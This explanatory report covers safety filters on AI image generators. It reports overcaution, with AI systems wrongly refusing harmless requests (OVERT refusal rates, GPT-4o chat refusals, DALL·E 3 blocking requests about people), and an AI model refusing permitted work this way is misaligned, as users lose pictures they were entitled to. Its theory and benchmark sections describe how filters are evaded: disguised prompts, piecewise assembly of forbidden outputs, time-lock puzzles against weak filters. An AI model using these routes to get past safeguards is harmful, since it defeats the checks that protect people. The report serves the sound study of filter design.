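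OpenAI tuned the program that looks for children in uploaded photographs to label doubtful cases as children. OpenAI reported that in a test on almost 4,000 images, the program found 97% of the photorealistic children, but one in five of the pictures it labelled that way showed something else. OpenAI did not allow users to edit pictures of children, so some young-looking adults could not edit pictures of themselves. It accepted this because mistaking a child for an adult would be much worse.

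The scores are rarely exact probabilities, and providers have to find a threshold by trial. When OpenAI cleaned the training data for DALL·E 3's image classifier, it ranked pictures by their scores from a Microsoft tool, then checked an evenly spread sample of 1,024 by hand to choose the threshold. A threshold can also become outdated, and *OpenAI Moderation API*, a set of third-party course notes, advises developers that they may need to recalibrate any score-based rule when OpenAI improves its classifier.

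Developers who call OpenAI's image models directly can set moderation to "auto", the default, or to "low", which OpenAI describes as less restrictive filtering. The same prompt may therefore pass in one app and fail in another that uses the same generator.

### Checks on the encoded text

Word lists and ordinary classifiers examine the words the user typed. A filter can instead examine the numbers that the generator's text encoder makes from those words.

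Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, studied the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, which adds a marker to the end of every prompt. They found that the numbers for this marker summarize the meaning of the whole text. Ordinary prompts and prompts written to get past filters fell into different clusters, so the researchers trained a small three-layer network to tell them apart. The check adds little computation because the generator has to encode the prompt anyway. It can also catch text that looks meaningless to a person but that the generator can still interpret.

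When SafeGuider judges a prompt unsafe, it searches for a version without the unsafe part and makes an image from that instead of refusing. Qi and colleagues report that every ordinary prompt in their tests still produced a picture, but a system that works this way will nearly always produce one. Whether the picture still matches the request is a fairer test, and they report that quality also stayed high. GuardT2I, an earlier filter, uses a language model to turn the encoded text back into ordinary words for a further check.

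The filter's handling of the textbook picture would depend on how close the encoder places surgery to gore. If the network's safe training examples included few operations, it might classify this one as violent, and the editor would get a tamer picture than she asked for. Nobody could easily tell her which word was responsible, because the network bases its decision on a long list of numbers. Each filter of this kind is also tied to one encoder, so a provider that changes its encoder has to retrain the filter. OpenAI's system cards don't list a check of this sort.

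### Language models that read the policy

A language model can check a request against the provider's written rules. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer gives the model a policy and the text to check, and the model writes out its reasoning before labeling the text. The developer can change the policy by editing the document, without labeling new examples or retraining the model.

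This makes it possible to enforce rules with exceptions, such as OpenAI's allowance for violence in art and fiction. Its rules for GPT-4o also allowed hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral contexts, as long as the picture didn't endorse an extremist cause. A word list can't apply these exceptions because it matches a symbol's name regardless of the picture's purpose.

A model applying such a policy to the editor's request would probably allow the picture, because surgery is not violence, a heart operation requires a bare chest, and nothing in the scene is sexual. But the model has no way to check who she is or whether the picture is for a textbook, and someone who enjoys looking at gore could write the same request. That hardly matters here, because the policy allows the picture either way. It matters much more when a picture is acceptable only for the stated purpose.

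These models still make many mistakes. OpenAI had its models judge texts under several policies at once, and counted an answer as right only if every label was right. The larger of the two open models scored 46.3%, and Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses internally, scored 52.2%. These scores show how hard it is to apply a whole rulebook correctly, not that the models are wrong about half the time on any single rule. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat a model that reasons from the policy.

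Reasoning is also slow and expensive. For content in general, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner assesses. This saves money, but Safety Reasoner cannot correct cases that the classifiers wrongly pass. In some circumstances, OpenAI lets the user continue while Safety Reasoner runs in the background and intervenes afterwards if it finds a problem. This is of little use when a check must finish before the generator starts. Speed matters to users here, since OpenAI advertises that one version of its latest image model can produce a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds.

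Harmless requests are most likely to be wrongly refused when they come with little context. If the editor had left out the textbook and asked only for a bare-chested man, a knife and a lot of blood, a careful model might well have refused. Chat models that decide for themselves what to refuse can also be overcautious. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator on conversations from outside testers who were trying to cause trouble. Adding the chat model's refusals to the other checks cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrong refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts meant to reflect everyday use, wrong refusals rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

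### From word lists to reasoning models

OpenAI's system cards show reasoning models taking over more of the work.

| Generator | Date of card | Checks on the request before the image |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | October 2023 | chat model's refusals, text classifiers, word lists, rewriting |
| GPT-4o image generation | March 2025 | chat model's refusals, text and image classifiers |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | April 2026 | safety classifiers, then a reasoning model that reads the text and any uploads |
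| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | September 2026 | language-model policy checks, then a reasoning model that reads the text and any uploads |

In 2025 OpenAI used its reasoning model to check only finished pictures. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's description of Images 2.0, the model also checked all text and images that went into the generator. In September a language model replaced the classifiers at the first stage too. OpenAI may still use word lists somewhere, since a system card need not mention every component, but they no longer appear among the main safeguards.

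A change of policy helps explain this. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator, its head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company would stop refusing whole sensitive subjects outright and would instead try to block only the pictures likely to hurt someone in practice. A word list is enough for blanket refusals, but a filter has to understand the request to allow satire of a politician while blocking a sexual picture of the same person.

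Before DALL·E 3's release, testers found that harmless words could get past the older checks and produce pictures OpenAI wanted to block. OpenAI took this as a sign that checking the input alone was not enough. In early use, the model also produced some nudity in medical settings, which its content policy did not allow, and OpenAI used those cases to improve the system. An overly broad correction would have blocked the textbook editor's picture too, so the fix had to distinguish acceptable medical scenes from prohibited ones.

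### Why check the prompt at all

Checking requests can save computing, which is one reason not to rely only on inspecting the finished picture, even though the picture is what does the harm. A word list or small classifier needs far less computing than the generator, so stopping a plainly forbidden request at the start takes less than making the picture and throwing it away. The saving shrinks when a large reasoning model does the checking, but the provider can use a simpler check for the obvious cases and keep the large model for the rest.

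The timing of a check can matter more than its cost. If a service generates a sexual image of a child and then blocks it, the image has still existed on the provider's computers, and making it may have been a crime. Refusing the request prevents the image from being made, so a faulty output check cannot release it.

The prompt can also contain information that the picture lacks. Suppose a user asks for a photograph of a flooded polling station and adds that it should persuade people in a certain town to stay at home on election day. The intent to deceive voters is clear from the prompt, but nobody could detect it from the picture, which would show only a building and some water. The same is true of a picture meant as a cruel joke about a classmate, if the user explains the joke to the chat model.

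OpenAI's own tests suggest that the prompt check helps even alongside a strong output check. When Images 2.0 was given deliberately difficult prompts in its standard mode, about 9% of the forbidden pictures it produced were caught by the prompt check but missed by the output check.

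## Theory: what a filter that reads only the request can and cannot know

A better classifier would correct only some of a prompt filter's mistakes. Even a filter that predicted the generator perfectly would allow some harmful pictures and refuse some harmless ones, because a request does not determine what the picture will look like or what people will do with it.

### The best a prompt filter can do

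In symbols, the picture is

x = G(p, z)

where G is the generator, p is the prompt and z is the random noise that the generator starts from. Whether the picture is harmful also depends on its context c, such as who the person in it is and where someone posts it. Let h(x, c) equal 1 if the law or the provider's policy forbids the picture in that context, and 0 if not. A prompt filter has to decide before the generator draws z, and it has no access to c beyond what the prompt mentions. The most it can work with is how often a prompt with this wording leads to harm:

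r(p) = probability that h(G(p, z), c) = 1, given p

The threshold rule for classifier scores applies here too: block whenever r(p) is above C / (C + H), where H is the cost of allowing a harmful picture and C the cost of refusing a harmless one. No filter that reads only the prompt can beat this rule, because for every prompt the rule picks the less costly of the two possible mistakes. The cost that remains is the average, over all requests, of

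the smaller of r(p) × H and (1 − r(p)) × C

A filter that reads only the prompt can avoid all errors only if every prompt either always leads to harm or never does. For any other prompt p, a share r(p) of the pictures will be harmful if the filter allows it, and a share 1 − r(p) of the refusals will be mistaken if the filter blocks it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 10,000 requests for one picture each:

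| Request | Number | r(p) | Harmful pictures | Harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, landscapes and logos | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 8,991 |
| People on a beach | 700 | 5% | 35 | 665 |
| A battlefield after the fighting | 200 | 40% | 80 | 120 |
| An openly gory scene | 100 | 95% | 95 | 5 |

If a harmful picture is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 20%, and the best filter blocks the battlefields and the gory scenes. It stops 175 harmful pictures and misses 44, most of them from the beach requests. It also refuses 125 requests that would have produced acceptable pictures, nearly all of them for battlefields. Even with perfect knowledge of the generator, the filter makes 169 mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 1% would cut the misses to 9 but raise the wrong refusals to 790. With a threshold of 50%, there would be 5 wrong refusals and 124 misses.

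Real generators do make harmful pictures from prompts like those in the first two rows. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, give a formal definition of such cases. They score the prompt and the picture separately and count harm amplification when

harm of picture > harm of prompt + a chosen margin

Their examples, made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, include harmless requests for a person crying over popcorn and for a completely normal human hand. Five or six trained raters also judged each of 1,125 pairs of prompts and pictures. The generators added sexual content to pictures of women significantly more often than to pictures of men, but there was no significant difference in how often they added violence. The pairs came from a public contest to find failures, so they do not show how often ordinary users get such pictures.

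In one of their tests, a prompt that gave only a man's race and sexual orientation produced a sexualised picture. Changing the race made little difference, but changing the orientation greatly reduced the sexual content. Even the best possible filter, which follows r(p) faithfully, would therefore be stricter with prompts that mention gay men, although the fault lies in the generator. Retraining the generator would lower r(p) itself, which adjusting the threshold cannot do.

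### Facts missing from the text

The battlefield request is risky because the generator's starting noise might produce a gory picture or a tame one. Checking the finished picture can show which it produced, but other uncertainties remain even after that check.

Suppose many users upload a photograph of an adult woman and ask to see her in a bikini, and that in 30% of cases she has not agreed to this. The pictures all show much the same thing, so the probability of harm is r(p) = 0.3 before the generator runs and still 0.3 afterwards. A picture made with her consent could be identical to one made without it. An output check uses the probability of harm given both p and x, which removes the uncertainty about z but may leave all of the uncertainty about c.

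The text of a request rarely establishes whether the person depicted has consented, whether a face belongs to a real private person, whether someone who looks 18 is 18, or whether the picture will later carry a false caption. A user who writes that the person has agreed may be lying. An admission is more informative, since few people would falsely confess that they lack permission. When Reuters tested Grok, it stated the lack of consent in the prompt, and the service failed to act on it.

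A provider can also write its rule so that the missing fact no longer matters, as X did when it banned bikini edits of real people. In the example above, such a rule would stop every picture made without consent, but 70% of its refusals would be of requests the woman had agreed to. Those refusals would be correct under the new policy, but they would still prevent users from making pictures with her consent.

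People who have seen both the prompt and the picture may also disagree about h. Hao and colleagues call harm "highly contextual" and recorded their raters' votes as percentages, so a picture that three of five raters found violent scored 60%. A filter trained on such labels reflects the raters' disagreement.

### Two readers of the same words

A real filter uses an estimate of r(p), written e(p), which comes from a word list or from a model other than the generator. If e(p) is too high, the service refuses requests that it should allow. If e(p) is below the threshold but r(p) is above it, the filter passes a request that the generator will probably turn into a harmful image. People trying to get past the filter search for prompts of this second kind.

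One of the filters that Zhang and colleagues compared matches the prompt against lists of terms, with 20 for bloody content and 440 for logos. Another applies a trained classifier to the output of CLIP, a network trained to match captions with pictures, whose text encoder several generators use. *SafeText* (2025) describes earlier research that found prompts with no explicitly unsafe words but with an encoded form close to that of a forbidden prompt. A word list would pass such a prompt, and the generator might still draw the forbidden picture. A classifier that works on the encoded text has a better chance of catching it.

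Users can also run into these gaps by accident. In one case that Hao and colleagues examined, the prompt described a person venting frustration, and the generator added a spatter of blood to the picture. They traced the blood mainly to the word "frustration". That word does not ordinarily imply violence, so even a filter that interprets English well has no basis for flagging it. The generator presumably learned the association from captioned pictures.

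Giving the filter the generator's own text encoder narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the rest of the generator determines how the encoded words will look as a picture. The surest way to estimate r(p) is to run the prompt many times and inspect the results. With 100 pictures, an estimate of 5% would have a standard error of about two percentage points. But the provider would have to generate all 100 before deciding on a single request, and it would do better to inspect the picture the user will receive.

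If the filter estimated each prompt's risk exactly, it would limit even a determined user. Every allowed prompt would have a risk no higher than the threshold, so getting a harmful picture would take at least five attempts on average with a threshold of 20%, and at least 100 with a threshold of 1%. This limit applies only to harm that is visible in the picture. A man who wants a false picture of his former wife already knows that she has not agreed, so for him the risk of harm may be 100% even if the average over all users is 30%.

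### Can a program judge meaning?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that engineering cannot completely close the gap for language models. They distinguish syntactic rules, such as a ban on listed words, from semantic rules, which forbid a text because of what it means or does.

Glukhov and colleagues first consider requests or answers that contain computer programs. They assume that the provider permits some program behaviours and forbids others. Rice's theorem (1953) then implies that no algorithm that checks prompts or answers can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permitted. They acknowledge that the theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory and does not strictly apply to real computers, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the task is hard in practice too.

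This undecidability argument has little force for an ordinary image generator. A diffusion model runs for a fixed number of steps and stops, so a provider can always find out what a given prompt and seed produce by running it, though this may take a lot of compute.

The second argument is about checking answers. It has three premises:

1. The model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer when the user asks for one.
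2. The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the checker does not know which one the user has in mind.
3. A transformed version of a forbidden answer is as forbidden as the original, provided that the user can reverse it.

Suppose some permitted answers are paired one-to-one with an equal number of forbidden ones. This pairing is a reversible transformation, so each of those permitted answers could encode its forbidden partner, and by the third premise the checker must forbid it. The only consistent policies are therefore to permit everything or to permit nothing.

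Glukhov and colleagues state that this does not prove the same for checks on prompts, and they did not prove it for pictures either. An image file is a finite string of symbols, so the pairing step would also apply to images. The first premise is doubtful, however, because a diffusion generator cannot apply an exact transformation to its own picture on request, although a chat model that also runs code might be able to.

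The third argument matters more for images. A user who knows how the parts of a forbidden output fit together can request each part in a separate conversation and then assemble them. A checker that judges one item at a time will allow every part, because each is permitted on its own. In the extreme case, Glukhov and colleagues show that a model with only two permitted answers could still reveal a forbidden text piece by piece, if it followed instructions well enough and nobody restricted those instructions.

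Most of this argument's requirements are easily met outside language models. Anyone with editing software can combine two generated pictures. But the user has to know how the parts fit together, and some harmful pictures are hard to split into harmless parts. In a gory picture, for example, one part has to show the wound, and a filter can block the request for that part.

A provider could get a guarantee by giving up most of the generator's usefulness. Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting a language model to a fixed set of templates checked in advance. The equivalent for images would be a greeting-card site that offers 200 prompts, each with a fixed seed, so that staff could look at all 200 cards before the site opens. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes a less drastic mechanism for language models, which adds randomness to the answers to limit how much forbidden information can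 leak but also makes them somewhat less useful.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

Another argument starts from money. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, observe that a provider wants its filter to be much cheaper than its model, and they prove that this creates an opening. Their main theorem rests on these premises:

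1. The filter runs much faster than the model. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) state this as a running time of t for the model and t^ε for the filter, where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 1/2, a model that takes a million steps faces a filter that takes a thousand.
2. The filter's builders can send the model test prompts and see the answers, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings when it makes a decision.
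3. Innocent prompts vary widely, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them. This rules out a filter that simply refuses everything.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody else can solve without a set amount of computing, however many processors they use.

The standard candidate for such a puzzle dates from 1996. Take a number a and square it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, which is the product of two large primes. The answer is

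a^(2^t) mod n

Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut to the answer, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. Nobody has proved that no other shortcut exists, though cryptographers have relied on this assumption for decades.

From these premises Ball and colleagues show that for any language model there is another, with a similar running time, that behaves almost identically on ordinary prompts but also responds to certain harmful ones. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot reliably tell these harmful prompts from innocent ones, because it would have to solve a puzzle that takes more time than it has. They extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts instead of refusing them, under a further assumption about watermarks that survive editing.

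The weak point is that Ball and colleagues designed the second model specifically to recognise and solve the puzzles, and they grant that its behaviour may look contrived. The theorem therefore shows that for some models, every low-compute filter fails, but not that this is true of the model behind any actual service. In a later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), they reply that an outside body which imposes a filter needs one that works for every model, so a single exception is enough to rule it out. This is a good answer for a regulator who wants one filter for the whole industry, but a weaker one for OpenAI or Google, which build filters for their own models and can study those models from the inside.

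The 2026 version adds some experiments with language models. Llama Guard 2, a small open-weight filter, let through 34% of 1,097 prompts written to defeat safeguards, and ShieldGemma, an even smaller one, let through 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts so that reading them took extra work, the shares rose to as much as 88% and 92%. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports a related experiment that obtained forbidden text from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. These results support the idea that a gap in computing power can be exploited in practice, though ShieldGemma missed 79% of the undisguised prompts for simpler reasons.

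Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about checking answers, which holds even if the checker has more computing power than the model. It covers only cases in which neither the checker nor the model can directly measure the harm. They note that a filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in the answer. For pictures, the theorem is therefore less relevant to gore than to something like a false news photograph, whose harm depends on what people believe and do after seeing it.

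### How much a worst case proves

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced an even broader result, a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts", but the proof does not support so strong a conclusion. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) derives it from a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The statement shown to be unprovable is that every program that prints a certain prompt is longer than some length n. This concerns how far the prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful, and a filter never has to settle it. A filter that refuses everything also lets no harmful prompt through, so any sound theorem of this kind needs a premise that excludes such filters. Ball and colleagues' theorem has one.

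NIST's practical advice does not depend on the proof. NIST recommends that developers keep looking for prompts that get through, update their defences and limit the damage when an attack succeeds, until finding a new weakness takes more resources than attackers have.

A filter can be useful even if an impossibility theorem correctly shows that some harmful prompt will get through. Such a theorem does not establish how many of these prompts there are, how hard they are to find or how many people will try. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues concede in *Position* (2024), a revised version of the earlier paper, that attackers may not be able to find or exploit the undecidable cases reliably. They do not concede this for disguised answers or for harmful outputs assembled from permitted parts.

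The best argument for filters is that they can refuse open requests without solving cryptographic puzzles, and most of Grok's users asked openly for what they wanted. Even with its unavoidable errors, the hypothetical service above would stop 80% of its harmful pictures while wrongly refusing about 1.3% of its harmless requests.

Image generators also allow a defence that Ball and colleagues' premises exclude, which is to use a filter that interprets text better than the generator does. Early versions of Stable Diffusion processed the prompt with a fairly small text encoder and used most of their computation to remove noise. A large language model used as the filter can extract far more meaning from the same text. If a request is too well hidden for this filter to interpret, the generator probably can't interpret it either and will draw something unrelated. The remaining danger comes mostly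 from associations peculiar to the generator, such as the one between frustration and blood, which a provider can look for by testing.

This defence weakens as generators move inside chat models. A model that reasons about the request, searches the web and plans the picture may be able to work out instructions that a quick filter cannot, which is the situation Ball and colleagues describe. OpenAI reduces this difference between filter and generator by having a reasoning model read everything that goes into Images 2.0. Ball and colleagues also conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. Their theorem shows that a much weaker filter can fail, but not that an equally strong one would succeed, so it doesn't quite establish their conclusion.

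## Tests with fixed sets of prompts

Theory can show that some harmful requests will get past a filter, but not how many. To measure this, researchers usually write a list of prompts in advance, send all of them to a system and count the results. Because the list doesn't change in response to what the system does, it mostly tests how the system handles undisguised harmful requests and innocent ones.

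### How researchers build and score a test

Researchers start with a list of risk classes, such as gore or hateful symbols, which they often take from providers' policies. They collect or write prompts for each class and run each prompt one or more times. A person or another model then labels each picture as harmful or not. If the system returns no picture, the researchers usually count that as a refusal.

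Failure rates depend on what the researchers count. Suppose every prompt has a 40% chance of producing a harmful picture each time it is run. If the researchers count harmful pictures, the failure rate will be about 40%. If they run each prompt twice and count a failure when either picture is harmful, the rate for the same model will be about 64% (1 − 0.6²).

Evaluating a filter requires both violating and harmless requests. Besides recall and the false positive rate, researchers measure precision, the share of blocked requests that violated the rules.

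Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 violate its policy. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate blocks 950 of the violating requests and 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 950 / 10,940, or about 9%.

A test set with equal numbers of violating and harmless prompts can overstate a filter's precision in use, because precision depends on how rare violations are. If the same filter blocks 950 of 1,000 violating prompts and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones, its precision is 99%, even though its recall and false positive rate are the same as in the service above. For even half of its refusals in that service to be correct, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%. A test with 1,000 harmless prompts is too small to confirm a rate that low. A filter that makes no mistakes on them could still have a false positive rate of 0.3%, which would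 mean about 3,000 wrong refusals per million harmless prompts.

### I2P and Unsafe Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, introduced one of the first large sets of prompts, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). They searched Lexica, a website that shows Stable Diffusion pictures together with their prompts, for 26 keywords and phrases in seven classes, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts written by real users. They ran each prompt ten times through Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no safety measures, then checked the pictures with two image classifiers, NudeNet for exposed genitalia and Q16 for many kinds of offensive content. The classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures.

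Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. Schramowski and colleagues concluded that suppressing "bad" words does not reliably prevent harmful pictures. The conclusion is sound, but the 1.5% figure makes word-based filtering look weaker than it is. Perspective was designed to detect abusive comments, and a prompt can describe a corpse without using abusive language. A filter designed for image requests would probably have flagged more of the prompts.

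The 39% also does not show how often ordinary prompts produce inappropriate images. Lexica's search matches keywords to pictures, so the researchers chose prompts that had already produced pictures close to the forbidden subjects. Schramowski and colleagues put the judge's false positive rate at roughly 9%, which would bring the true share down to about 33% if the judge missed no inappropriate images.

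Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unsafe Diffusion*, based their risk classes on generated pictures. They ran 4,047 prompts from Lexica and 4chan, a message board known for extreme content, through Stable Diffusion. The Q16 classifier flagged 4,840 of the 12,141 resulting pictures, and the researchers grouped these into five classes: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. The classes therefore reflect what the model produces, but this method can't reveal kinds of harm that Q16 doesn't detect.

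"Unsafe Diffusion" tested four open-weight models on three sets of probably harmful prompts and, as a baseline, on captions of ordinary photographs. Overall, 14.56% of the pictures were unsafe. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had the highest rate, at 18.92%. The same version had a rate of 39% on I2P, but this test used a different judge and included harmless captions in its average, which explains the lower figure.

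Old prompt sets can also give misleading results on new models. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, ran 1,184 prompts, most of them from Lexica, 4chan and I2P, through seven newer models with external safeguards switched off. Two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 seemed the safest. On one group of long prompts, 28% and 20% of their pictures were unsafe, compared with 61% for Janus Pro, a multimodal language model that can also make images.

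The researchers then examined the output for 50 of the 4chan prompts. Of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 80% were garbled, and the automatic judge had rated nearly all such pictures safe. When the researchers replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, 75.5% of the pictures were still garbled, so the cause was the model's failure to understand the text, not a safety mechanism. When they translated one group of prompts into Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models got a perfect score of zero for the same reason.

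### T2I-RiskyPrompt

Zhang and colleagues presented T2I-RiskyPrompt at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. They argued that most earlier sets covered few classes of content and left out copyright and politics, and that most relied on automatically generated labels that nobody had checked. They also said that too many of the prompts failed to produce the intended content. Across eight models, 74.1% of the pictures generated from the new set were risky, compared with 45.5% for Unsafe Diffusion and 32.0% for I2P.

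The new set has six primary classes: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. These divide into 14 subclasses. Violence, for example, has one subclass for weapons and conflict and another for bloody content. The researchers gathered 12,251 prompts, partly from older sets. For copyright infringement, they had GPT-4o write prompts from pictures of 203 Disney and Pokémon characters and the logos of 200 companies.

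GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts to clarify their meaning and emphasise the risk class. It refused to rewrite the pornographic ones, so the researchers trained an open-weight model to do so. They removed near-duplicates and checked the labels by hand. Finally, they ran each prompt through the generators Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and discarded any that failed to produce the intended content. This left 6,432 prompts, each with a note on what makes its images risky.

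Throwing out the failures guarantees a higher success rate. The set is useful for comparing generators, but the rewriting turned most of it into plainly harmful prompts, which are the easiest kind for a text filter to catch. The vaguer I2P prompts produce fewer harmful pictures but are probably a harder test of a prompt filter.

Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt twice on each of eight open-weight models and counted a failure if either picture was risky. The average failure rate across the 14 classes ranged from 77.4% for PixArt to 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3. They concluded that more capable models carry more risk because they follow instructions better. The garbled pictures that Leng and colleagues found support this explanation. However, Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest rate partly because it had been used to help select the prompts.

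PixArt produced explicit pornography for only 20.8% of the relevant prompts but bloody content for 91.2%. The researchers take this and milder cases as signs that developers work on preventing pornography and neglect other risks. A test with only one or two classes of harmful content would have missed this pattern.

They also added filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how often prompts still led to a risky picture:

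| Filter | What it checks | All 14 classes | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% | 97.6% | 67.6% | 73.7% |
| Word list | prompt | 11.9% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| Trained text classifier | prompt | 17.0% | 1.3% | 26.1% | 62.7% |
| Sexual-image classifier | picture | 66.2% | 17.2% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| Q16 | picture | 51.0% | 83.4% | 18.0% | 72.0% |
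| All four together | both | 8.9% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 2.3% |

Zhang and colleagues infer that risk is easier to detect in a prompt than in a picture. The word list is poor evidence, because they built it from the same prompts they tested it on. For most classes they took the 20 most frequent risky words, and for political figures, logos and cartoon characters they took every name in the set. The trained text classifier is better evidence, since they did not build it from this set, but they compared it with specialized classifiers. An image classifier that looks only for sexual content was bound to do badly on an average over 14 classes.

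The set contains no harmless prompts, so it can't measure how often the word list would block them. The list for "other disturbing content" includes "dark", "messy" and "ants". A filter that used it would block a prompt for a children's book illustration of ants at a picnic.

### Harmless requests that services refuse

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often image generators refuse harmless prompts. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky, in nine classes, and 1,785 harmful ones for comparison. One harmless prompt asks for a tutorial on blowing up buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. Google's Gemini wrote the prompts and screened out harmful ones. People who checked 100 prompts per class agreed with more than 92% of its "harmless" labels in every class. The researchers then kept the prompts that Chameleon, an open-weight model, was particularly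 likely to refuse.

They tested five systems on up to 1,800 of the harmless prompts and on the harmful set:

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3 through the developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an image checker | 2.0% | 3.0% |

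Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Systems would show this pattern if they set different thresholds for refusing prompts. For example, the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 refused 88.0% of harmless prompts about individuals' private information, while the developer version refused 7.5%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied a stricter policy to the general public.

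Strictness does not explain all the differences between the systems. The developer version of DALL·E 3 refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than FLUX1.1 Pro or Imagen 3, so it distinguished better between the two. On illegal activities, some systems refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74.0% of the harmless prompts and 67.0% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. In one pair, a request for a video-game scene about drug smuggling was refused, but a request for a realistic version of the scene was not.

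Rewording the harmless prompts reduced refusals but often changed what the user had asked for. For prompts about illegal activities, the refusal rate of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 74.0% to 3.0%, but only 44.0% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause trouble. OpenAI's tests show a similar gap between difficult and everyday prompts. An older experiment, reported in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), gives a rough idea of the rate for ordinary prompts. Researchers ran 4,614 ordinary photo captions through Stable Diffusion, and its image checker flagged 36 of the results, or 0.8%. Some of those flags may have been correct. Providers have since replaced most of these systems, so the figures are better evidence of how filters go wrong than of how often current ones do.

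People can also disagree about which refusals were wrong. OVERT treats the educational use of copyrighted material as harmless, but three vision models rated up to 24.5% of the pictures made from its copyright prompts as harmful, depending on the system. A provider that forbids copyrighted characters altogether would consider many refusals of these prompts correct.

### Which people and subjects get blocked more

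Filters make more mistakes on some subjects than on others. *CuRe* (2025), a test of how well generators depict different cultures, obtained pictures from DALL·E 3 for only 33.5% of its requests about people. For food, fashion, art and other subjects, the rate was between 78.5% and 97.6%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 returned pictures for 98.8% of the requests about people, so DALL·E 3's checks probably caused its low rate.

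A more recent test found that two current services differed widely in how often they returned no picture. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,831 descriptions of everyday scenes related to known stereotypes, such as a person sprinting on a track, and requested three pictures of each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image returned nothing for 21.2% of the requests, mostly in the race, religion and profession classes, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned nothing for 0.3%. A missing picture could be a technical failure, but such failures would probably not concentrate on particular subjects.

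A single word for a group sometimes seems to be enough to get a prompt refused. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) reports that DALL·E 2 refused some requests for a portrait of a smiling transgender person stroking a dog. It also refused versions with the word "cisgender", so the filter may have been triggered by any term about gender identity, perhaps in combination with "stroking".

In other cases the filter applies the same rule to everyone and the bias comes from the generator, as with the prompts mentioning gay men that Hao and colleagues tested. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) describes a test with prompts that didn't mention gender, such as a doctor in an office. A filter for sexual images would have blocked 4.8% of the pictures showing only feminine-looking people and 3.1% of those showing only masculine-looking people. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*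 also found that the checker flagged pictures generated from captions about women more often, but could not determine whether the generator had sexualised the women or the checker was stricter with them.

There is good evidence that generators contribute to differences in how often filters block pictures for different countries. Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of 50 countries, each followed by the word "body". For Japan, more than 75% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35% across all the countries. An accurate nudity filter would therefore block pictures for Japan more than twice as often as average.

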